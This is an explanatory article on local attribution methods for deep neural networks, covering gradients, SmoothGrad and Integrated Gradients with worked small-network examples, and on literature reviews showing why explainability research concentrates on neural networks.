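# Local explanation methods for deep neural networks, and why the field concentrates on them

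## What does it mean to explain one prediction of a neural network?

A local explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave one output for one input. It is usually a list of numbers, each measuring how much one part of the input contributed to the output. The methods that produce these lists belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning that aims to make models' outputs understandable to people. Doctors, engineers and a model's developers can use the lists to check whether a prediction is based on relevant information.

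*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one mix, the network predicts low strength. In the explanation, low cement content and below-average age lower the prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag (a by-product of ironmaking) partly offsets them. An engineer can compare this explanation with what is already known about concrete. If an irrelevant measurement had received most of the weight, the engineer would have had a reason to distrust the prediction, however accurate the network was on average.

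### The network as a function

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a score. The function is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer consists of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to z to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, called the bias. The nonlinear function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

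Anyone who has the weights can recompute every step of this function. Without the nonlinear functions, it would also be easy to explain, because a chain of weighted sums collapses into a single weighted sum, and one could read off its weights. The ReLUs prevent this because each one is on or off depending on the input, so the effective weight of a pixel can differ from one photograph to the next.

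A network that sorts inputs into classes returns one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Researchers usually explain the logit, because the probability of a class can rise just from the scores of other classes falling. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using logits when they generated images that a network would score highly for a class.

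Many explanation methods start from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when each input feature changes slightly. After an ordinary forward pass, backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output. At each weighted sum, it multiplies the derivative by the weights, and where several paths meet, it adds their contributions. At each ReLU, it leaves the derivative unchanged if the unit was on and sets it to zero if the unit was off. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to change the weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the computation continues to the input, so a single backward pass gives the derivative for every feature.

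Convolutional networks are a long-established design for images. Their layers contain filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A ReLU follows, and pooling layers shrink the maps, commonly by keeping only the largest number in each neighbourhood. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how early filters respond to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. Simonyan and colleagues trained the network they studied on 1.2 million images. It had five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256, followed by fully connected layers that ended in 1,000 class scores.

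A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and patches in images. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates all the vectors in two steps. In the attention step, the network computes weights for each token over the tokens it can draw on, then uses those weights to add a mix of their information to the token's vector. In the other step, a small network of weighted sums and nonlinear functions processes each vector separately. After the last layer, a language model converts the last token's vector into one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine how likely each token is to come next. One prediction of a language model is usually the choice of a single token, so an answer of 200 tokens contains 200 predictions.

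### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes a model's overall behaviour. One global technique searches for the input that gets the highest possible score for a class. Samek and colleagues point out that such a prototype is of little use for an individual case near the boundary between two classes, where people want to know which features count for the output and which count against it. Identifying those features requires a local explanation.

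A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, for example by choosing a linear model or by training a concept bottleneck model, which must compute its predictions from concepts that people have specified. Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-specific method uses the internal parts of one kind of model, such as the layers of a neural network. A model-agnostic method only feeds in inputs and records outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a commercial service whose weights are unavailable.

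Most methods in this field produce an attribution, which is a list of numbers (a1, ..., ad), one per feature. A feature is any unit of the input that receives a score, such as a pixel, an image region, a token or a column of a table. For an image, a heatmap of these numbers over the pixels is called a saliency map. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, notes that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. This is unfortunate because some of these words suggest quite different quantities.

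To say what a feature contributed, one needs an estimate of what the output would have been without it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) likens this to the way people blame a cause, by implicitly comparing the outcome with one in which the cause was absent. An ordinary image network can't accept an input with a missing pixel, so the analyst has to put some number there. The input that stands for "feature absent" is called the baseline, written x'. A black image is a common choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the average input, random draws from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image.

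The choice of baseline can greatly change how much a feature appears to contribute to a prediction. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a ReLU network on 2,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects. One feature added its own value, which averaged 2. That feature should contribute about 2 in a typical case if the baseline is zero, but about 0 if the baseline is the feature's own average. Both numbers are correct because they compare the same case with different alternatives.

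Completeness is the requirement that the attributions account for the whole difference between the output and the baseline output:

a1 + a2 + ... + ad = f(x) − f(x')

This property is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta. It fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. If the output differs from the baseline output by 1 and there are two features, attributions of (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) both satisfy it.

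### Three questions behind one heatmap

Most people read a heatmap as showing which pixels mattered. "Mattered" can be defined precisely in at least three ways, and the pixels that matter can differ between them for the same prediction.

One version of the question is which parts of the input would change the output if someone altered them slightly. The gradient measures this sensitivity directly. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the gradient as the machine-learning counterpart of adjoint sensitivity, which weather forecasters have long computed to trace a forecast back to the initial conditions it depends on. An attacker also needs to know the sensitivity to find a tiny change to an image that flips its classification.

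Another version asks what share of the score each feature accounts for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate this from sensitivity with an example that needs no network at all. Suppose capital in ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments, and someone has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2. The next dollar should go into x2, where it returns $10 instead of $1.05. But of the final $115,000, x1 supplied $105,000 and x2 only $10,000. The ranking reverses, and neither ranking is a mistake. (Confusingly, Ancona and colleagues call the sensitivities "local" attributions and the shares "global" ones, although both concern a single input.)

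The same gap appeared in the network that Koenen and Wright trained. For the features with a simple additive effect, the gradient was close to 1 whatever the feature's value. It correctly described how the network responds to small changes, but not how much the feature had added to a given prediction.

The third version of the question is what the network computes between input and output. Barez and colleagues point out that input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that link them to the output. Two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still compute them differently, one perhaps through a robust rule and the other through a brittle shortcut. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, aims to identify these computations. Though the questions differ, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric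 AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers use much the same tools, such as perturbations and gradients, to assign credit to input features, training examples or internal components.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that people read too much into heatmaps. People use attribution methods to learn which features are responsible for an output, but the methods estimate only a local sensitivity, or a contribution relative to a baseline that the analyst picked. They also don't identify causes in the outside world. Changing the cement figure in the input shows how the network's prediction responds, but real concrete may behave differently. Samek and colleagues suggest that explaining a prediction of poor health could hint at possible therapies. That seems fair as a source of hypotheses, but guiding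 treatment would require much more, since attributions become causal only under certain assumptions about the data. According to Sarpong and Commey, authors rarely state these assumptions, and the data satisfy them even more rarely.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs and one ReLU is enough to show why dividing up a score is hard:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

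The hidden unit has weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, and the network's output is 1 minus the unit's activation. At the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. At the input (2, 1), it receives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and returns 0, so the output is 1.

The output depends only on the sum x1 + x2. When the sum is 0.5 the output is 0.5, and when the sum is 1 the output is 1. For larger sums the output stays at 1, so the input (2, 1), whose sum is 3, also gives 1. This flattening is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network with the same plateau to show where existing methods go wrong.

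The formula x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives the same output as the original network for every input. Yet at (2, 1) its ReLU is on, while the original network's ReLU is off. Someone who inspected the two networks would therefore describe different internal computations, although no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

The output has risen by 1 from the baseline, and completeness requires the attributions to x1 and x2 to add up to 1. One could argue that x1 should get a larger share because it moved twice as far from the baseline, or that the shares should be equal because the network treats the two inputs exactly alike. The function alone does not determine the split, so every method has to add another principle.

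### The families of methods

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods into seven families by their formulas and shows nine methods producing visibly different maps for one photograph of a bird. The families also differ in how much computation they need. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so masking them one at a time takes 50,176 forward passes, while a gradient takes one backward pass. The main families differ in the access they need and in what they return, as follows.

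| Family | Access needed | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Derivatives at the input | Rate of change of the score for each feature |
| Integrated Gradients and its relatives | Derivatives at many points between a baseline and the input | Signed shares that add up to the output minus the baseline output |
| Layer-by-layer propagation (layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT) | Weights and activations of every layer | Signed shares of the score, or of its difference from the baseline output |
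| Class activation maps (such as Grad-CAM) | Feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually with gradients | Coarse heatmap of image regions |
| Perturbation (such as occlusion) | Inputs and outputs only | Change in the score when a feature is masked or altered |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Inputs and outputs, plus a baseline or sample of data; some faster versions use the model's internals | Each feature's contribution, averaged over all orders of adding features |
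| Local surrogate models (LIME) | Inputs and outputs only | Coefficients of a simple model that imitates the network near the input |
| Attention-based scores | Attention weights inside a transformer | Score for each token or image patch |

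## Why does most of this research concern neural networks?

Most new explanation methods are made for neural networks. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, coded 312 papers that each introduced a method for explaining a machine-learning model. The model was a neural network in 75% of the papers, and 64% explained single predictions.

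People who apply the methods also work mainly with networks, though by a smaller margin. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saarela and Podgorelec, 2024) covers 512 journal articles that used explanations in a practical task, such as diagnosing cancer or detecting credit card fraud. Networks appeared in 59% of the articles and tree-based models in 37%. (A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many such trees.) Of the articles, 53% gave only local explanations and another 29% gave both local and global ones. Most articles (79%) used only post-hoc explanations, while 12% relied on models that are interpretable by design and 9% combined the two.

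### What the two reviews counted

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers and similar items, and papers that did not explain a machine-learning model, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new method. Two of the conferences, CVPR and ICCV, deal only with computer vision, where neural networks are the standard tool, and the list includes no statistics or medical journals. Nauta and colleagues consider the selection representative enough to extrapolate to the whole literature, but that is doubtful for the mix of model classes, since a statistician with a new way to explain a regression would probably publish elsewhere.

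The title search could also have lowered the figure, because it misses papers whose titles name a specific technique. Sundararajan et al. and Shrikumar et al. both presented methods for explaining neural networks at ICML 2017, one of the twelve conferences, and neither paper's title contains any of the search words.

The categories also overlap. Besides the 75% of papers on networks, 17% covered "other" models, usually ones their authors had designed for one task, and 15% offered methods their authors considered usable on any model. These three groups alone add up to 107%.

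Saarela and Podgorelec searched Web of Science in February 2024 for journal articles published since January 2021 that mentioned "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI" together with a word such as "application" or "process". They excluded conference papers and articles that introduced a method without applying it to a specific problem. Their sample undercounts simple models because, as they note, decision trees and logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) appear in many articles that don't list them as explainable AI, and the search would miss those articles.

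Neither percentage shows that networks get more attention than their popularity would predict. Saarela and Podgorelec say the mix of models in their sample is comparable to that in general use, though they give no figures for general use. If they are right, people who apply explanations have no special interest in networks and explain whatever models they are using. The same might be true of people who develop new methods. Networks are the main subject of machine-learning conferences, but Nauta and colleagues coded only papers on explanation, so their study gives no conference-wide share to compare with the 75%.

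The method papers concern neural networks more often than the applications do. Part of the gap probably comes from where the reviewers looked. The conferences attract people who build networks, while the journals attract engineers and medical researchers, who often work with tabular data. The reviews also cover different periods. But I would expect a gap even between samples from the same year and venue, because a model class can be popular without needing new explanation methods.

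A team that explains a gradient-boosting model can use the existing SHAP method, including TreeExplainer, a version optimised for trees. The resulting article is then a new application to tree models rather than a new method for explaining them.

Inventing methods remains the field's main activity. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, surveyed 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 77% proposed new methods. Few methods become widely known. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) gathered algorithms from recent survey papers and found that about 82% appeared in fewer than five surveys. Counts of method papers are therefore better evidence of what researchers develop than of what people use.

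### Other counts, and methods by type of data

An earlier review of applications, *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Islam et al., 2022), found a similar order. Of the 137 articles it covered, 63 used neural networks, 21 used ensembles such as random forests, and 10 used single decision trees.

The more recent counts are smaller and come from medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 studies that tested explanations on users, and 37 used neural networks, mostly convolutional ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reviews 70 studies from 2017 to 2025 and has the highest share of networks. Of those studies, 28 used convolutional networks, 18 used recurrent networks (an older design for sequences) and 7 used transformers.

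| Review | Papers | Neural networks | Next largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 new methods | 75% | Task-specific and other models 17%, any model 15% |
| Islam and colleagues | 137 applications and methods | 46% | Ensembles 15%, single trees 7% |
| Saarela and Podgorelec | 512 applications | 59% | Tree-based 37%, support vector machines 11% |
| *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* | 82 user evaluations | 45% | Tree-based 20%, rule-based 6% |
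| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* | 70 healthcare studies | 76% | Tree-based 24% |

Neural networks have the largest share in every row, ranging from under half to three quarters. The samples differ too much to show a trend. Transformers account for only a tenth of the 70 healthcare studies, so these counts mostly describe explanations of older designs.

The choice of method depends heavily on the type of data. Saarela and Podgorelec found that articles on tabular data often used LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and measure how the output changes. Articles on images frequently used methods that work through the network's layers, such as Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

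Two medical reviews show how widely the choice of explanation method can differ. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies that classified photographs, of which 47 reported an explanation method. Grad-CAM appeared in 31 of the 47, SHAP in 3 and LIME in 1. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* covers 121 studies, of which 61 reported explanations. There, 45 studies ranked features by importance, 9 used SHAP, and 23 used models that are interpretable by design, such as logistic regression. *Explainable AI in healthcare* covers a mixed set of 36 studies on imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation, of which about 21 used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM and about 11 used LIME.

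### How networks took over

Explanation research is older than the current interest in neural networks. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 papers and found sporadic work in the 1970s and 1980s, beginning with a program that helped doctors make diagnoses. Interest grew slowly until about 2010.

Early local methods covered many kinds of classifier. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed comparing a classifier's output for a case with its output when the value of one feature is unknown. They approximated the output without that value by averaging the classifier's output over the feature's possible values. The method works for any classifier that outputs probabilities. In 2010 David Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability to explain individual decisions. For classifiers that have no usable gradient,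 they first fitted a smooth function to the classifier's predictions and used that function's gradient.

Support vector machines also had their own explanation research. These models separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and this boundary can be hard to describe in terms of the original features. Researchers extracted if-then rules from the trained models or drew pictures of what the models had learned. This work mostly stopped after 2017. Among the specialised reviews that Vilone and Longo list, eight concern neural networks, two concern support vector machines and one concerns Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another.

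Research shifted toward neural networks after their success in image recognition. In 2012 a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later, Simonyan and colleagues computed gradients for a similar network to see which pixels its class scores depended on.

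The number of papers rose somewhat later. Nauta and colleagues included only eight papers from 2014 and 2015 together, then a growing number each year from 2016, with a marked jump in 2018. Vilone and Longo attribute the rise mainly to the popularity of machine learning, particularly deep learning. The timing fits that explanation, but yearly paper counts can't rule out other causes.

### Which of the proposed reasons have evidence?

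Performance is the most common explanation, and it has the best support. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) says post-hoc methods predominate because black-box models, whose workings people can't readily follow, often outperform interpretable ones. The ImageNet result is a clear example. The 70 healthcare studies also fit this explanation, since tree-based models were common on structured clinical data, while neural networks were used for more complex inputs.

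Still, the dominance of neural networks can be overstated. Saarela and Podgorelec found tree-based models in 37% of the applications they coded, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) that the vast majority of modern machine-learning approaches use neural networks.

A second reason, from the same work on education, is that people can't read a network's decisions from its matrix of weights. For example, the network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x), which has one input and one hidden unit, returns 6x for any positive x and 0 for any other x. Doubling the 3 and halving the 2 gives f(x) = 1·ReLU(6x), which returns the same output for every input, so the 3 had no meaning of its own. By contrast, the 10 in the earlier investment formula can be read directly as the return on each extra dollar. The network that won ImageNet in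 2012 had about 60 million weights, and nearly all of them multiplied the outputs of hidden units that nobody had named.

The claim about weights is correct, but other models are hard to read too. Nobody can take in a forest of 500 trees at a glance. Islam and colleagues observed that explanations of support vector machines and ensembles were also mostly post-hoc and local, and gave the same reason, that users can't see how these models reach their outputs. Opacity explains why people need post-hoc methods, but it is a weaker explanation of why they build so many more for networks than for forests.

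Researchers do not always explain opaque models more often than less opaque ones. In the oral cancer review, where the inputs were photographs, 37% of the studies reported an explanation method, compared with 50% in palliative care. The comparison is loose because the palliative care figure includes feature rankings, which are very easy to produce, but it goes against the idea that researchers explain a model because they can't understand it.

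Another proposed reason is the appeal of heatmaps. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, but a picture made from 50,176 pixel scores can show at a glance that a network responded to a bird's head. Tabular data doesn't need a heatmap because its columns already have names, so a ranked list is enough. Nauta and colleagues found that most heatmap explanations concern images, but the idea that heatmaps drew researchers to neural networks is still conjecture. It is plausible, given that a third of the method papers in this literature offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

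Gradients give networks a technical advantage because one backward pass scores every pixel, without the thousands of forward passes that masking needs. Trees have no useful gradient. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Saarela and Podgorelec note that gradient methods apply only to certain models, such as networks with differentiable layers.

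Gradients save computation mainly when there are many features. Masking each column of a 20-column table takes only 20 forward passes, so a gradient saves little, and trees have their own fast methods. This is consistent with the use of gradient methods for images and perturbation for tables. But it doesn't show that saving computation attracted researchers to networks, since Grad-CAM also produces a convenient picture and most image models were already networks.

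#### Why the explanations are mostly local

One reason to explain a single prediction at a time is that the whole function is complex. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. But a network with 20 ReLUs has up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 on/off patterns, each with its own weighted sum. A complete global explanation would have to cover every pattern that occurs, while a local explanation can concentrate on the pattern at one input or a few patterns around it.

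One alternative is to train a simple model to imitate the network on all inputs. Nauta and colleagues found few papers that do this. They suspect that researchers avoid it because nothing guarantees that the simple model produces the same outputs for the same reasons as the network. Islam and colleagues report that the global imitations in their sample lacked accuracy.

*Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) also describes local explanations as the most common kind for deep networks. Nauta and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that users and developers may care more about specific decisions or that global methods may be harder to develop. Of the 49 papers in their collection that applied or evaluated existing methods instead of introducing one, 82% dealt with single predictions, which might mean that local explanations are also easier to apply and compare.

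#### Funding and shared benchmarks

Funding may have contributed. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on explainable AI in 2017, and the jump in papers came a year later. But LIME and SHAP had appeared in 2016 and 2017, and the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018, so the timing isn't enough to separate the effect of funding from theirs. Showing that funding favoured neural networks in particular would require comparing grants by model class, which none of these reviews does.

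Shared benchmarks probably also contributed to the focus on neural networks, though the reviews don't measure how much. Anyone can download a network already trained on ImageNet, run a new method on the same photographs that other papers use and print the heatmaps side by side. This makes a paper on image networks easy to produce and to compare with earlier work.

### Do legal duties depend on the kind of model?

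The main European rules apply to automated decisions whatever kind of model is used, so they are not a strong reason to concentrate on neural networks. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Vilone and Longo read it as granting a right to an explanation, though its text is narrower, mentioning human intervention and the right to express a view and contest the decision. On either reading, the duty depends on the automated decision and its consequences, whether a neural network or a logistic regression produced it.

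The EU based its artificial intelligence rules on the level of risk. Article 13 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, quoted in *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output". The requirement depended on the system's purpose and did not name a class of model.

The law could still affect research indirectly. A bank that must give reasons for refusing a loan can use a simple model and read the reasons from it, or use a complex one and add a post-hoc method. Only the second option creates demand for the methods in this field. Some financial firms may prefer the first. In Saarela and Podgorelec's sample, finance accounts for 9% of the applications of linear and logistic regression and 6% for tree-based models, but only 1% for neural networks. They take this as a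 sign that users in finance especially want to see how their models work. Legal pressure could explain the difference, but so could the fact that financial data usually come in tables.

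## What does the gradient say about a prediction?

The gradient measures how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, and it takes little computation. But it can be zero for features that produced the score, and for photographs it tends to look like random noise. The main remedies average gradients over many inputs.

### Gradient maps

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. A deep network has no fixed weights of this kind, but close to one particular photograph a linear function approximates it:

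S(x) ≈ w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wdxd + b, where wi = ∂S/∂xi at that photograph

The gradient gives the weights in the first-order Taylor expansion of the score. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so each pixel has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and kept the largest for each pixel. The resulting map shows where the score is sensitive, but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

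They expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to enter a contest for locating objects in ImageNet photographs. Their program started from the most sensitive pixels and spread to areas of similar colour, since a map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object. With five guesses per image, it failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. The network had learned only from class labels, without outlines or boxes, so its gradients evidently carry some information about where objects are.

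A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi

For a linear model, gradient times input is exactly the amount that feature i adds to the output. In the earlier investment example, the products are the two investments' shares of the final capital. Gradient times input also makes sharper pictures, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. And if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background gets a score of 0.

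### Saturation

The gradient can miss an input's contribution to the output. In the small network from the first section, f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the two inputs at (2, 1) produce the whole rise in the output from the baseline. But the hidden unit is off at that point, so both derivatives are 0, and so are both products of gradient and input.

The gradient correctly describes small changes, since nudging either input would leave the output at 1, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this problem with a formal requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient fails this requirement because, with x2 fixed at 0, moving x1 from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the derivative at 2 is 0.

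### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of deep networks are speckled, with high scores on seemingly random pixels. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives may fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that their values at any one image mean little.

To look for such fluctuations, they added imperceptible noise to a photograph and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel changed substantially. ReLU networks are prone to this because the gradient jumps when a ReLU switches on or off, and a large network has many ReLUs that a tiny change can switch.

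Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [∇f(x + ε1) + ... + ∇f(x + εn)]

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives, and each ε is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the standard deviation of the noise was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, with little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found these maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They were judging appearance, and had no correct answer to compare the maps with. If the speckle did reflect the network's reasoning, removing it would make the map less accurate.

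The average does have an exact meaning. Let F(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise, which is a smoothed version of the network. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇F(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε)

As Sarpong and Commey point out, SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of the smoothed network, provided the derivatives keep their signs. Taking absolute values before averaging can give a different result. For example, a network can compute f(x) = |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The derivative is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. At x = 0, half of the noisy copies fall on each side, so the signed derivatives average to 0, which is the slope of the smoothed function at its lowest point. The absolute values average to 1.

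Published definitions of SmoothGrad differ on when to take absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues average signed derivatives and discuss absolute values as an option for displaying the result, while Sarpong and Commey's main formula takes absolute values before averaging. That formula gives a high score to a derivative that keeps flipping sign, although SmoothGrad was meant to cancel such fluctuations.

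The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. For example, about half of the noisy copies give a black pixel a value below black, which no real image can contain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that these invalid values cause up to 12.6% of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps.

Smoothing doesn't solve saturation either. Suppose the inputs of the small network range from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, or 15% of that range. At (2, 1) the inputs add up to 3, and the derivatives stay at zero unless the noise brings the sum below 1, which happens in roughly one noisy copy in a million.

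### Integrated Gradients

To find out where a score came from, one has to look at inputs for which the score was still changing. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, collects gradients along a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. With a black baseline, this line is a series of copies of the photograph that gradually brighten from black. Each point on it has the form x' + α(x − x'), with α running from 0 to 1, and the score of feature i is

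IGi = (xi − x'i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi dα, with the derivative at x' + α(x − x') and α from 0 to 1

The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travelled.

Completeness follows in a few lines. Let g(α) = f(x' + α(x − x')) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

g'(α) = (x1 − x'1) · ∂f/∂x1 + ... + (xd − x'd) · ∂f/∂xd

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this equals f(x) − f(x').

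The kinks of the ReLUs don't affect the integral as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example where the line runs along a kink instead. The function is max(x1, x2) and the line goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal everywhere on this line, so the derivatives don't exist at any point on it.

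#### The small network, step by step

With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the point at α is (2α, α), and its inputs add up to 3α. The hidden unit receives 1 − 3α, so it is on until α reaches 1/3 and off afterwards. While it is on, the output equals x1 + x2 and both derivatives are 1. Once it is off, both are 0. Each derivative therefore averages 1/3 over the whole line. Since x1 travelled 2 and x2 travelled 1, the scores are

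IG1 = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 and IG2 = 1 · 1/3 = 1/3

They add up to 1, the full change in the output.

For a real network, a program approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x') and adding points if the two don't match. In the small network, 20 points give scores of 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.9, while 100 points give 0.66 and 0.33. This check detects numerical errors but doesn't test whether the baseline is sensible.

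Gradient times input is the crudest version of this calculation. It uses a zero baseline and takes the gradient only at the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that it matches the full calculation with a zero baseline when the network's output scales in proportion to its input, as in ReLU networks without biases. The small network has a bias, and there gradient times input gives (0, 0) while the full calculation gives (2/3, 1/3).

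Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. When the researchers examined the architecture, they found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network couldn't tell those atoms apart. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. The molecule case is more convincing because the researchers confirmed the fault in the architecture.

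### Does anything single out the straight line?

Completeness alone doesn't favour 2/3 and 1/3, because other splits also satisfy it. Suppose x1 first rises from 0 to 2 while x2 stays at 0, and then x2 rises to 1. The output reaches 1 during the first stage, so x1 gets the whole score. In the opposite order, x2 raises the output to 1 before x1 changes, so x2 gets the whole score. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2, which is its Shapley value.

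Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should have. Later work added others.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x') |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
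| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores |
| Symmetry | Two features with interchangeable roles get equal scores if their values match in the input and in the baseline |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no score is negative |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores the same |
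| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values |

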